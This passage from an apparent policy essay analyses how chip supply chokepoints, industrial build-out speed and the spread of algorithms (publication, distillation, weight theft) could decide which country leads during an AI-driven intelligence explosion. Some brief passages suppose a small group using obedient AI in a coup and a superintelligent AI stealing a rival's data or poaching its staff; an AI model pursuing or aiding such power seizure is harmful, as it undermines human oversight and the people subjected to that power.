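However, Farrell and Newman based their theory on finance and the internet, and mention supply chains only as a likely further case. Chip supply differs from finance because a company that loses access to TSMC keeps the chips it already bought, while a bank that loses access to SWIFT cannot send its next payment through the network.

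A supplier's leverage depends on how much harm it can do by refusing to sell, how long the target needs to find a replacement, and how badly the target can hurt the supplier in return. Fishman uses similar tests to distinguish chokepoints from mere market leadership.

A large market share gives a country lasting leverage only if others cannot quickly replace its supply. In January 2020, the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and Chinese export limits caused severe shortages. Within a year, American factories had quadrupled their production of N95 masks. China has much more leverage over rare earths, because a typical mine takes nine years to start producing. China earned $3.4 billion from exporting rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024. Fishman compares this with an estimated loss of over $600 billion to the American economy if supplies of one of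 these elements, neodymium, fell by 30%.

Only one company makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and replacing it as a supplier would take many years. Replacing a supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would take less time, because three companies already make it and could expand production. Cutting off supply also gives other countries a reason to find alternatives, so a supplier may gain more by keeping the threat available than by carrying it out.

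### How quickly a cut-off takes effect

If suppliers stop selling chips to a country, its share of the world's AI compute falls only as the rest of the world adds more. Suppose a country has 30% of all AI compute when its suppliers cut it off, and the world total keeps tripling every year because other buyers take the chips it would have bought. If the country's existing chips keep working, its share after t years is 30% divided by 3^t.

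The effect is slower if the refusal comes further up the supply chain. If TSMC stops accepting a country's orders but completes those already in production, chips keep arriving for another 16 weeks. If ASML refuses to sell machines to a country that makes its own chips, the country's existing factories can keep producing at the same rate but cannot expand. The table shows the three cases. The last one assumes that the country made enough chips before the cut-off to hold its 30% share.

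| Time since the cut-off | Share if suppliers deny finished chips | Share if TSMC stops taking orders | Share if ASML stops selling machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Six months | 17% | 24% | 27% |
| One year | 10% | 14% | 21% |
| Two years | 3% | 5% | 11% |

An explosion that lasted only a few months could be over before any of these measures had much effect. If two countries each start with 30% of the world's compute and suppliers cut one of them off from finished chips, the country still being supplied has 1.7 times as many chips as the other after six months, but only a third more on average over that period. A moderately better algorithm could make up the difference. After two years, the supplied country has nine times as many chips, and has had 3.6 times as many on average, which would be very hard to overcome.

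The country's share depends on how fast the world stock grows. If the stock doubled in a year, the country would still have 15% of it after that year without new chips. If better chip technology made the stock grow tenfold, the country would have only 3%. Suppliers therefore gain leverage in the kind of explosion that this view predicts, because old chips lose value fastest when new ones are improving and increasing in number.

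These figures may understate ASML's leverage, because chip-printing machines need regular servicing and spare parts. If ASML withdrew its engineers as well as refusing new orders, the output of existing factories could fall. The figures also leave out the effect of an early threat. A developer that expects to need new chips in two years has reason to make concessions now, particularly if it cannot tell how much progress it can make through software alone.

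### The shortages of 2026

The main constraint on chip production has moved several times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies it as packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory. In the second half of 2025, four American chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). All three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines to equip them.

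Packaging has become less of a problem. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that the shortfall in CoWoS packaging would narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026. But Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* estimates that Nvidia secured about 650,000 packaging wafers for 2026, roughly half of expected output. A large buyer can thus limit its rivals' supply by booking capacity early, without owning a factory.

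Advanced wafers were at first easier to obtain than HBM, nearly all of which already went into AI chips. Epoch AI found that the four designers used only about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, because most went into phones, computers and other products. The designers could get more by outbidding those customers, but they have less room to do so as new AI chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Sohail (2026) reports in *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* that TSMC could not keep up with demand in June, even though it was making up to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month.

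That month, TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that it would be a long time before the company could meet demand (Morales, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'*, 2026). By September, TSMC's forecast of the equipment it needed had almost doubled in six months, and it was building 13 factories in Taiwan and five or six abroad (AsiaAI.FYI, *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply*, 2026). On 4 December, Wei said that TSMC had no spare wafers left and jokingly told customers to complain to senior executives of the equipment companies ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, which he said had not supplied enough machines (SETN, *沒多餘晶圓了！*, 2026).

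Wei has an obvious interest in blaming suppliers, but the shortage has plausibly spread from memory to wafers and the machines that make them. The evidence for a memory shortage is stronger, because all three memory makers have sold out, while TSMC can still move some wafers from phone chips to AI chips.

The shortages confirm that companies cannot quickly increase their stock of chips by much. They are weaker evidence that AI research is short of chips, because developers use many of their chips to serve customers. A developer that thought it was close to an intelligence explosion could move some of those chips to research while it waited for new ones.

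The supplier whose product is scarcest may have less power than one that is harder to replace. HBM is scarce now, but SK Hynix's competitors could replace some of its output within a year or two. Even if ASML sold enough machines to meet demand, it could still stop the construction of advanced chip factories by refusing to sell more. Shortages mainly let suppliers choose which customers to serve first.

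### Could the suppliers' governments bargain alone?

In principle, the Netherlands and Taiwan could each severely disrupt AI chip production on its own. Making an AI chip requires every step in the chain, so ample supplies of memory and photoresist are no use without wafers. South Korea has less power because Micron, an American company, makes about a fifth of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and could expand production. Japan has strong positions in many materials, but its government would have to coordinate several companies to use them all.

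The United States could retaliate against any of these suppliers. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all rely on American tools, and chip designers everywhere rely on American software. Refusing to supply American designers would also be very expensive. They bought more than 90% of the HBM and advanced packaging by value in 2025, so SK Hynix or TSMC would immediately lose nearly all its AI business. Its former customers would still have their existing chips. If no other buyer could use the chips, the world stock would stop tripling, so the American share would fall more slowly than in the table.

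China could have been an alternative customer. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks there in December 2024 alone, worth about $1.4 billion, before new American export rules largely closed that market. The rules deprived South Korea of a large customer and made its companies more dependent on American ones. This is the best evidence against the idea that supplier countries can set their own terms.

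Taiwan has the most valuable factories, but it probably has the least freedom to use them against Washington because it relies on American support to deter an attack by China. TSMC is also moving some production to the United States. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) reports that the company plans six to more than ten advanced factories in Arizona, along with packaging plants and a research centre. Under Farrell and Newman's theory, each of these would give the United States legal power over a hub that only Taiwan's government could previously control.

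But that transfer will take years. According to ForcedAlpha, a supply-chain website, chips made in Arizona still had to return to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC was also building more than twice as many factories in Taiwan as abroad. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that Wei dismissed the idea that South Korea could replace Taiwan's AI supply chain. Wei is not a neutral source, but the construction figures support his claim for the next few years.

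The Netherlands has more room to bargain, since it faces no equivalent security threat from China and ASML has no competitor in EUV. But ASML depends on German optics and lasers and makes some of its light sources in California. Germany and the United States could therefore obstruct Dutch policy almost as effectively as the Netherlands could obstruct theirs.

A coalition would be stronger, because the United States would find it harder to punish four allies at once than one. The four could ask for a guaranteed share of new chips, data centres on their own territory or a voice in decisions about the most capable systems. But Taiwan and South Korea compete for the same business, and each country would be tempted to accept a separate deal. In the most realistic form of shared power, the United States leads but has to give its suppliers something in return. The suppliers would get the best terms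 before an explosion began, while the United States still needed to buy chips for several more years.

### What AI research would do to the suppliers

If AI takes over chip research, suppliers could become more valuable at first. Cheap research labour would raise the value of everything researchers still need, such as test wafers, working factories and records of past failures. TSMC, ASML and Zeiss own most of these. Much of their knowledge is unwritten, so an AI developer cannot simply collect it and train a model on it. A supplier could rent AI researchers, give them access to its records and extend its lead over newcomers.

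AI would also make it quicker to replace a supplier, but the time needed for building and testing would limit the gain. Suppose it would take ten years to develop an alternative to Zeiss's mirrors, half spent on thinking and half on building and testing. AI that did the thinking ten times as fast would reduce the total to five and a half years, and even infinitely fast thinking would leave five. Better simulations might replace some of the tests, but someone would still have to build the equipment and learn to make the mirrors reliably.

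Digital work has much less of this protection. AI might soon help a company design chips as good as Nvidia's or write its own design software, and Google and Amazon already have their own chips. American companies dominate both chip design and design software. Lithography, materials and fabrication, where allied countries are strongest, would be the hardest to replace. AI-driven chip research could therefore weaken some of Washington's leverage over its allies before it weakens the leverage they have in return.

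But the United States would gain new leverage if the AI that did the research was American. A developer could refuse to rent its best models to ASML or TSMC, or offer them to a competitor such as Intel. Refusal would slow a supplier's research without stopping its factories, so the effect would be gradual, much like that of refusing to sell chips. Suppliers could reduce the risk by using models from several developers or running open-weight models on their own computers.

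AI could also reduce the number of advanced chips that developers need, for example by finding methods that use less memory or run well on older processors. Lower demand for HBM would weaken South Korea's position but might not affect TSMC's, while methods that run well on older processors would weaken both TSMC and ASML. Developers already have a strong reason to look for ways to use less memory, which made up about two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components by the end of 2025.

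The physical steps in the chip supply chain would be much less protected from competition once robots could build and run rival factories. Countries that could quickly provide land, power and materials on a very large scale would then have an advantage.

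## The view that countries able to build fastest win in the end

If an intelligence explosion depended on new factories, mines and power plants, it would last for years, and a country that started behind would have time to build enough to take the lead. Today's stock of chips would soon matter little, and a country's position would depend mostly on what it had built since the start. Davidson and colleagues expect such a full-stack intelligence explosion to give a larger role to countries like China and Saudi Arabia, which are willing and able to expand industry quickly.

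Better algorithms would only partly make up for a shortage of electricity or machinery, because a rival with enough extra chips can overcome a lead in software. A country behind in software may also be able to copy or rediscover much of what it lacks, but it has to build all its power stations itself.

### Three phases of an industrial explosion

Researchers at Forethought call rapid, AI-driven growth in physical production an industrial explosion. Their essay *The industrial explosion* divides it into three phases. In the first, AI directs people who still do the manual work. A model might talk an inexperienced electrician through wiring a data centre, or redesign a production line around the machines a factory already has. The essay estimates that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If it took five years, output would double every 18 months, compared with roughly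 every 30 years for national economies in recent history. The estimate is bold because better instructions do not increase the number of workers or speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete.

In the next phase, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. The essay's co-author Tom Davidson has estimated that industry would double in size about once a year soon after AI and robots could do all the work.

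The last phase is atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines build products by placing individual atoms or molecules. Living cells already do something similar. Davidson and colleagues point out that a population of fruit flies, including their brains, can double in days, so fast replication of computing hardware is at least physically conceivable. They add that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, and that more flexible hardware might take longer to make.

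These phases favour different countries. While people do the work, a country needs many workers and factories for AI to direct. Once robots take over, it needs energy, materials and a robot industry. Atomically precise manufacturing could return the advantage to whoever has the best AI, because the size of existing industry would hardly matter. A plant that doubled every week, starting at one-thousandth the size of a rival's entire industry, would match it in ten weeks if the rival's industry barely grew. The view that the fastest builders win therefore holds only if the first two phases last long enough for conventional construction to decide the outcome.

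### How a faster builder overtakes a larger one

Suppose one country's industrial base is half as large as its rival's but doubles every 12 months, while the rival's doubles every 18. After three years, the smaller base has grown eightfold and the larger one fourfold, so the two are level. After six years, the country that started behind has twice as much industry.

More generally, if the rival's base is S times as large, the number of years needed to catch up is log₂(S) divided by the difference in doublings per year. The table assumes that the smaller base doubles every 12 months.

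| Size of the smaller base at the start | Rival doubles every 15 months | Rival doubles every 18 months | Rival doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the rival's | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| A quarter | 10 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| A tenth | 17 years | 10 years | 7 years |

A head start for the larger country delays the point at which a smaller, faster-building country overtakes it. If the larger country begins its rapid growth a year earlier, a country with half as much industry needs five years from its own start to overtake it, instead of three. The smaller country must also keep up its faster pace throughout. If it builds faster only because it grants permits more quickly, its rival can respond by changing its own rules, which is easier than learning to make advanced chips.

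### Electricity, robots and construction times

China is well ahead in current construction. It added 543 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2025, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The United States added 53 GW, including batteries, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The robot figures below come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The Gulf power figures cover only renewables and come from Zawya's *Saudi leads GCC renewables growth as Oman, Qatar post fastest gains*.

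| Added in 2025 | United States | China | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity capacity | 53 GW, of which 15 GW is batteries | 543 GW | Saudi Arabia 5.7 GW, United Arab Emirates (UAE) about 1.1 GW |
| Solar power | 27 GW | 315 GW | Nearly all of the Saudi increase |
| Industrial robots | About 38,500 | 354,000 | Fewer than 10,500 in any one country |

China installed more industrial robots than all other countries combined. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together installed about 130,000. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed in China. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the government's plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses. Having many industrial robots gives China more of the suppliers and engineers it would need to develop robots that build robots, but it does not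 put China close to doing so, because most of today's industrial robots repeat a narrow set of movements.

The tenfold gap in new power capacity overstates China's advantage in usable electricity, because four-fifths of its additions were wind and solar, which depend on the weather. Consumption is a better guide. China used 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to CGTN's *China's power consumption hits record 10.4 trillion kWh in 2025* (2026). That was more than twice American consumption and 5% more than the year before. The increase alone could power about 57 GW of data centres around the clock.

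China's expansion of power capacity has slowed in 2026. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) gives total capacity at the end of 2025 as 3,890 GW, and Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) gives 4,160 GW at the end of October. That is an increase of 270 GW in ten months, about a third less than the same figures imply for the first ten months of 2025. The average plant ran for 214 fewer hours than in the same months of 2025, so some of the new capacity may be hard to use. But a country with idle power plants could supply new data centres quickly if it had the chips to fill them.

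American developers planned to add a record 86 GW of generating capacity in 2026, but their plans often slip. In mid-2025 they expected to add 64 GW that year, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025), and they finished 53 GW. Two large offshore wind farms were among the projects delayed into 2026.

Construction times depend heavily on what a country builds. A solar farm can take a year or two, while the last two reactors completed in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took about ten years. China builds reactors faster, but it added only 24 GW of nuclear capacity between 2016 and 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016*. China builds quickly mainly because it uses mass-produced equipment, such as solar panels,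 that it can install in many places at once. An industrial explosion would probably depend on mass-produced equipment too.

The Gulf states have money, sunshine and governments that can approve very large projects, but little existing industry to expand. Saudi Arabia nearly doubled its renewable capacity in 2025 but is still some way from its target of getting half its electricity from renewables by 2030 (Semafor, *Saudi Arabia nearly doubles renewables capacity in 2025*, 2026). A 5 GW AI campus planned in the UAE could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

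The campus has also become a military target. The UAE is revising its plans because of the Iran war, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026) reports that the country will replace the single ten-square-mile site with a network of smaller, hardened ones. That would probably cost more and take longer. On these figures, the Gulf could host and finance a good deal of AI infrastructure, but unlike China, it is in no position to lead an industrial explosion.

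### Whether authoritarian states have an advantage

Davidson and colleagues suggest that authoritarian countries might generally do better than democracies in a full-stack intelligence explosion. Such countries may have looser rules for industry and may be able to keep savings rates higher, leaving more output to invest.

Savings would matter more than they do today if machines could do all the work. In an ordinary economy, a country that keeps building factories eventually runs short of people to work in them, so extra investment brings less and less growth. Investment in robots would also supply the workers. On Forethought's *ForeCast* podcast, Stanford economist Phil Trammell describes capital and labour becoming "gross substitutes" under full automation, meaning that machines would replace workers so readily that a shortage of workers would no longer hold back output.

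Growth would be roughly proportional to the share of output a country reinvested. Ignoring wear and tear, if a country that reinvests 60% doubles its industry every 12 months, one with the same technology that reinvests 40% doubles every 18 months. As in the illustration above, the faster country would catch up with a rival twice its size in three years.

But voters might accept high investment if growth were that fast. Suppose a democracy cut consumption from 60% of output to 40%. Consumption would fall by a third at first, but if output doubled every year, it would return to its old level in about seven months and keep doubling every year after that. The government could soften the initial fall by borrowing.

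The argument about permits is weaker still, because a place does not have to be authoritarian to build quickly. Texas accounts for about 17 GW of the solar power and 13 GW of the batteries that American developers planned for 2026, several times what Saudi Arabia added in renewables in 2025. China's lead probably owes more to its huge manufacturing base than to its form of government. A democracy could also suspend many of its planning rules in an emergency. The United States went much further in the Second World War, when it converted car factories to make aircraft. An authoritarian government's advantage may be that it can take such steps before the emergency is obvious to everyone.

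### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country that kept growing faster than others could end up dominating them without a war. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He starts with an equation for a country's output at time t,

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. At any moment, the growth rate is k times current output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. This happens because an economy run by AI and robots can turn output into more labour, which produces more output.

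If k is the same everywhere, the largest economy grows fastest and its lead widens. Davidson gives the example of a leader with 50% more output than a follower. At today's growth of 3% a year, the follower needs about 14 years to reach the leader's current output. The leader stays 14 years ahead as both economies speed up, but once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the follower's.

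Differences in building speed can reverse this result, because when growth accelerates, the country that starts out growing faster eventually pulls ahead, even if it is smaller. Suppose the half-sized country in the earlier illustration initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 12 months, and its larger rival at a rate equivalent to doubling every 18. The smaller country's k is then three times as high. Under Davidson's equation, it catches up after about 13 months, compared with three years if both growth rates stayed constant.

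Trade makes it harder for any one country to pull away. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow alone, other countries could trade among themselves and would become the larger, faster-growing economy. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Above that share, it could refuse to trade and still win, so it could also demand favourable terms. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

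Davidson compares AI with the industrial revolution to show that one country might outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. In the notes to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson applies an eightfold gain to today's economies. The United States now produces one unit for every three produced elsewhere, so producing eight for every three would give it about 72% of world output. China now produces one for every four, and the same gain would give it two-thirds.

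Britain's rise shows that very large shifts in countries' shares of world output are possible, but it is poor evidence for how large the next shift would be. Britain started with a tiny share, its rise took four centuries, and it never came close to half of world output. Other countries also adopted its machines and methods, and some overtook it.

Davidson finds technological diffusion of that kind the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover new technologies, while others can learn by buying its products and taking them apart. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and each sale would make the United States richer while helping other countries catch up. To outgrow the rest of the world, the government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Davidson thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their restrictions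 on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He also considers a coup, after which a small group could use obedient AI to impose the necessary discipline.

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Whoever captured most of the sun's energy would control far more energy than any economy on Earth. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world economic output could take much more than 60% of those resources. Other countries would have strong reasons to stop it from trying.

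### Whether a lead of a few months is enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputed the argument about diffusion on the forum LessWrong. If a country with superintelligence made progress at 100 times the normal speed, he wrote, people elsewhere would still take the usual months or years to copy its products, which would be obsolete by then. Spying would also become harder once no human employees knew the important secrets. He thought that with a six-month lead, China or perhaps even Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

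Kokotajlo (2019) made a related argument from history. He judged that any great power of the industrial era could have taken over the world if it had been 30 years further ahead of the others. If AI makes history move 10 times faster, a lead of about three years might be enough, or about four months if history moves 100 times faster.

Davidson replied that copying should speed up too, because other countries would have powerful AI of their own and copying a finished product is easier than inventing one. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind would be far too weak to keep up. Davidson largely agreed that this would be true during a fast software explosion. He estimated that a six-month lead could then amount to about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, perhaps equivalent to 1,000 times as many researchers who are also faster and much cleverer. But he argued that software progress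 would eventually slow. If industrial growth still had years to run, countries like Germany could then get nearly equal AI and use the remaining time to catch up.

Kokotajlo expects the two explosions to overlap, so the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful industry by the time others had comparable AI. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on how quickly industry can double. The table shows what a country would gain in six months of rapid growth if the rest of the world did not grow.

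| Time for the leader's industry to double | Growth in six months | Share of world total, starting from 25% (United States) | Share of world total, starting from 20% (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4-fold | 32% | 26% |
| 3 months | 4-fold | 57% | 50% |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 96% | 94% |

If industry doubles in about a year, as Davidson estimates, a six-month lead does not bring the United States or Israel near half of world output. Six months is enough for the United States if industry doubles every three months, but new factories would then have to produce as much as went into building them within three months. Israel produces only about 0.5% of world output and would need nearly eight doublings to reach half, so even monthly doubling would not be enough in six months without a lot of foreign industry. Kokotajlo's case is plausible if superintelligence quickly develops something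 like atomically precise manufacturing, but a lead of months is too short with anything like present construction methods.

### Losing in software and winning in industry

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and Will MacAskill, suggests that an authoritarian country could lose the race to advanced AI but still become the dominant industrial power. This is most likely in the bumpy scenario, where software progress slows before most industrial growth has happened. A country a year behind in AI would soon have systems almost as good as the leader's, and building faster could then decide the outcome. It would need enough chips to run those systems, and chips are China's main weakness.

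The software leader could respond by using industry in other countries. Davidson expects this to happen without any plan, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. For example, American AI would direct workers in German factories to build the first advanced robots, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too.

American AI companies and the German government would then each have some power over the factories. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices, keep most of the profit and instruct its models not to help customers copy American technology. If several companies competed, the German manufacturers would keep more of the profit. In either case, the German government could tax the factories and, in a crisis, seize them. But factories that depended on American models might stop working if the supplier withdrew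 the models. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the mines, railways and plantations that European colonisers built abroad, which the local population did not control even though they were on its territory.

Buying the industry outright would be very expensive. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, so even $1 trillion would buy only 0.25% of it each year. A company could try to grow its own instead. Starting with $1 trillion of factories and robots, it would need nine doublings to reach $512 trillion, which would take nine months at one doubling a month. Davidson thinks a company is unlikely to manage this before a competitor catches up or its government intervenes, though he later judged it more plausible for a company that had already been through a software explosion.

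Established manufacturers could also hold out for better terms. Davidson argues that ASML could refuse an AI company's offer, wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo replies that a superintelligent AI could get around this by hiring away ASML's staff, paying its suppliers more or stealing its data. These methods would work less well against a large state that had its own security services and controlled its factories.

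China could refuse to let American companies buy or run its industry. The United States would then have to rely on its allies, but the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together install little more than a third as many industrial robots as China. To use its advantage, China would need AI good enough to direct its factories before American-led industry had grown too far ahead. It would have to develop that AI itself or obtain it from abroad, so its prospects depend heavily on how quickly advances in software spread.

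## The view that algorithms and data spread too fast to be controlled

A training method is information, so a company that learns its rival's method can use it at once, and the rival cannot take it back. On this view, software is a poor way to keep lasting control, because within months of one developer finding a better method, others will have learned it, worked it out for themselves or trained a model that performs almost as well without it.

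The best evidence for this view is the record of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes Meta's Llama 2 70B, from mid-2023, as the first open-weight model to approach the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds that several of the most important open-weight models since then were only about two to six months behind the best public closed models at release.

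A leader that wants to keep a method secret has to stop every leak, because rivals need only one to copy it. Copying also takes fewer resources than research, because the copier can skip the ideas that failed. In the earlier illustration with two firms, the leader's software ends up 83 times as good as that of a follower with half the chips. If the follower could copy each improvement after three months, the leader's software would be about 6 times as good at that point, or about 23 times with a six-month delay.

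### Papers, new jobs and rediscovery

Algorithms spread most quickly through publication. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that large companies also read the academic literature and can copy what smaller rivals publish. Publication keeps developers close together but does little to help those with few chips overtake those with many.

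Researchers also take what they know to new employers. Some have left OpenAI for the French developer Mistral. Louie reports in *GLM-5.2 Closes Most of the Open-Weight Gap in Ten Weeks* that Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, has joined OpenAI. California, where most American frontier developers are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor. But higher pay draws many researchers to the leading developers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, and $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

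Even without a paper or a new recruit, rivals can often reconstruct a method from the finished product. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies produced similar models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although Epoch's figure for o1 is speculative. Just knowing that something works helps a company decide where to spend its research budget.

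AI systems that do research could make simultaneous discovery more common. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) tested two ways for a model to learn from the results of its own research ideas. Rewarding the model for ideas that worked improved its average idea but not its best ones, because the model settled on simple ideas. Companies that train similar models this way may often find the same simple improvements at about the same time. This convergence is not inevitable, since the other approach, an evolutionary search that built on earlier results, found a training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the standard method.

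All these routes take time. Epoch AI notes that even if a company understood a rival's methods on the day of release, it would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. They would have little reason to run so many experiments if copying gave them everything they needed.

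### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its maker produced them. The developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. AI companies usually call this distillation.

Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, scored 94.3% on a test of competition mathematics, close to R1's 97.3%. On difficult science questions, it scored 62.1% to R1's 71.5%. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. Distillation seems to transfer narrow skills much more easily than broad knowledge.

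Distilling a model takes a modest amount of data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of training on Claude's outputs. Google has made similar complaints, and Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly prompted Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 times to find out how it worked. Collecting 4 billion tokens from 100,000 prompts would require answers averaging 40,000 tokens each, so that campaign was probably too small to copy Gemini broadly, though it could have copied a particular skill.

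These disputes are hard to settle because ordinary business customers also send many questions and keep the answers, and outsiders cannot see what data the accused company used for training. A developer can limit suspicious accounts or hide its model's reasoning, but stricter limits also inconvenience paying customers. The surest defence is to stop selling the best model, but the developer then loses the income from it.

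Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed to match a model several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A developer using distillation also has to build its own system for training by trial and error if it wants strong reasoning across many tasks. Distillation is therefore more useful for approaching the performance of a model already on sale than for building its successor.

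### Theft and the security of model weights

A rival that stole a model's weights would avoid the whole training run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A company can make the weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave its servers. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days, which would give security staff a chance to notice.

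Methods are harder to protect than weights because the employees who use a training technique have to know it, and they can describe its main idea in a conversation. Someone who steals only the weights gets a working model but not the data, the training methods or the record of failed experiments, and still needs enough chips to run the model.

Tighter security can slow research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI paused some training in 2026 and later resumed part of it under tighter security. OpenAI imposed further restrictions in August after tests suggested that its Astra model might have advanced hacking abilities. The share of chips going to Astra-class models fell by about 59% in a week, although other models took up most of that capacity. A company in a close race might be reluctant to accept such interruptions.

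### How far behind open-weight models are

A company that is behind has more reason to publish its weights than the leader does, because publication attracts users and outside developers and reveals little that competitors don't already have. *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, from the news site Transformer, argues that releasing weights makes sense for a country like China while its models are behind the frontier. But companies change their policies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, and the company later moved towards closed ones. Baidu moved from closed models towards open ones after the success of DeepSeek's R1.

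Raschka measures the lag from the release of the first public closed model that scored as well as the open one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, the lag for future models could therefore roughly double.

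A typical training run takes longer than the 64 days, so Moonshot could not have studied the finished Claude model and then trained an equal from scratch in that time. It must have been working in parallel, perhaps with help from earlier Claude models, or have quickly improved a model it already had. Even perfect secrecy about a new model would not have kept Moonshot much further behind.

The lag looks longer in other measurements. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The best open-weight model in this field in October, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4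 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own tests of hacking ability to measure how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the lag was broadly unchanged.

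The measured lag also depends on the test. Developers can train on the questions in public tests, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, using 17 tests in all. An estimate of three months is therefore probably too low.

An attempt to restrict a dangerous ability can fail even if other developers take several months to catch up. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The restriction gave defenders time to repair software, but did not give Anthropic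 or the American government lasting control over who had the ability.

### What the lags miss

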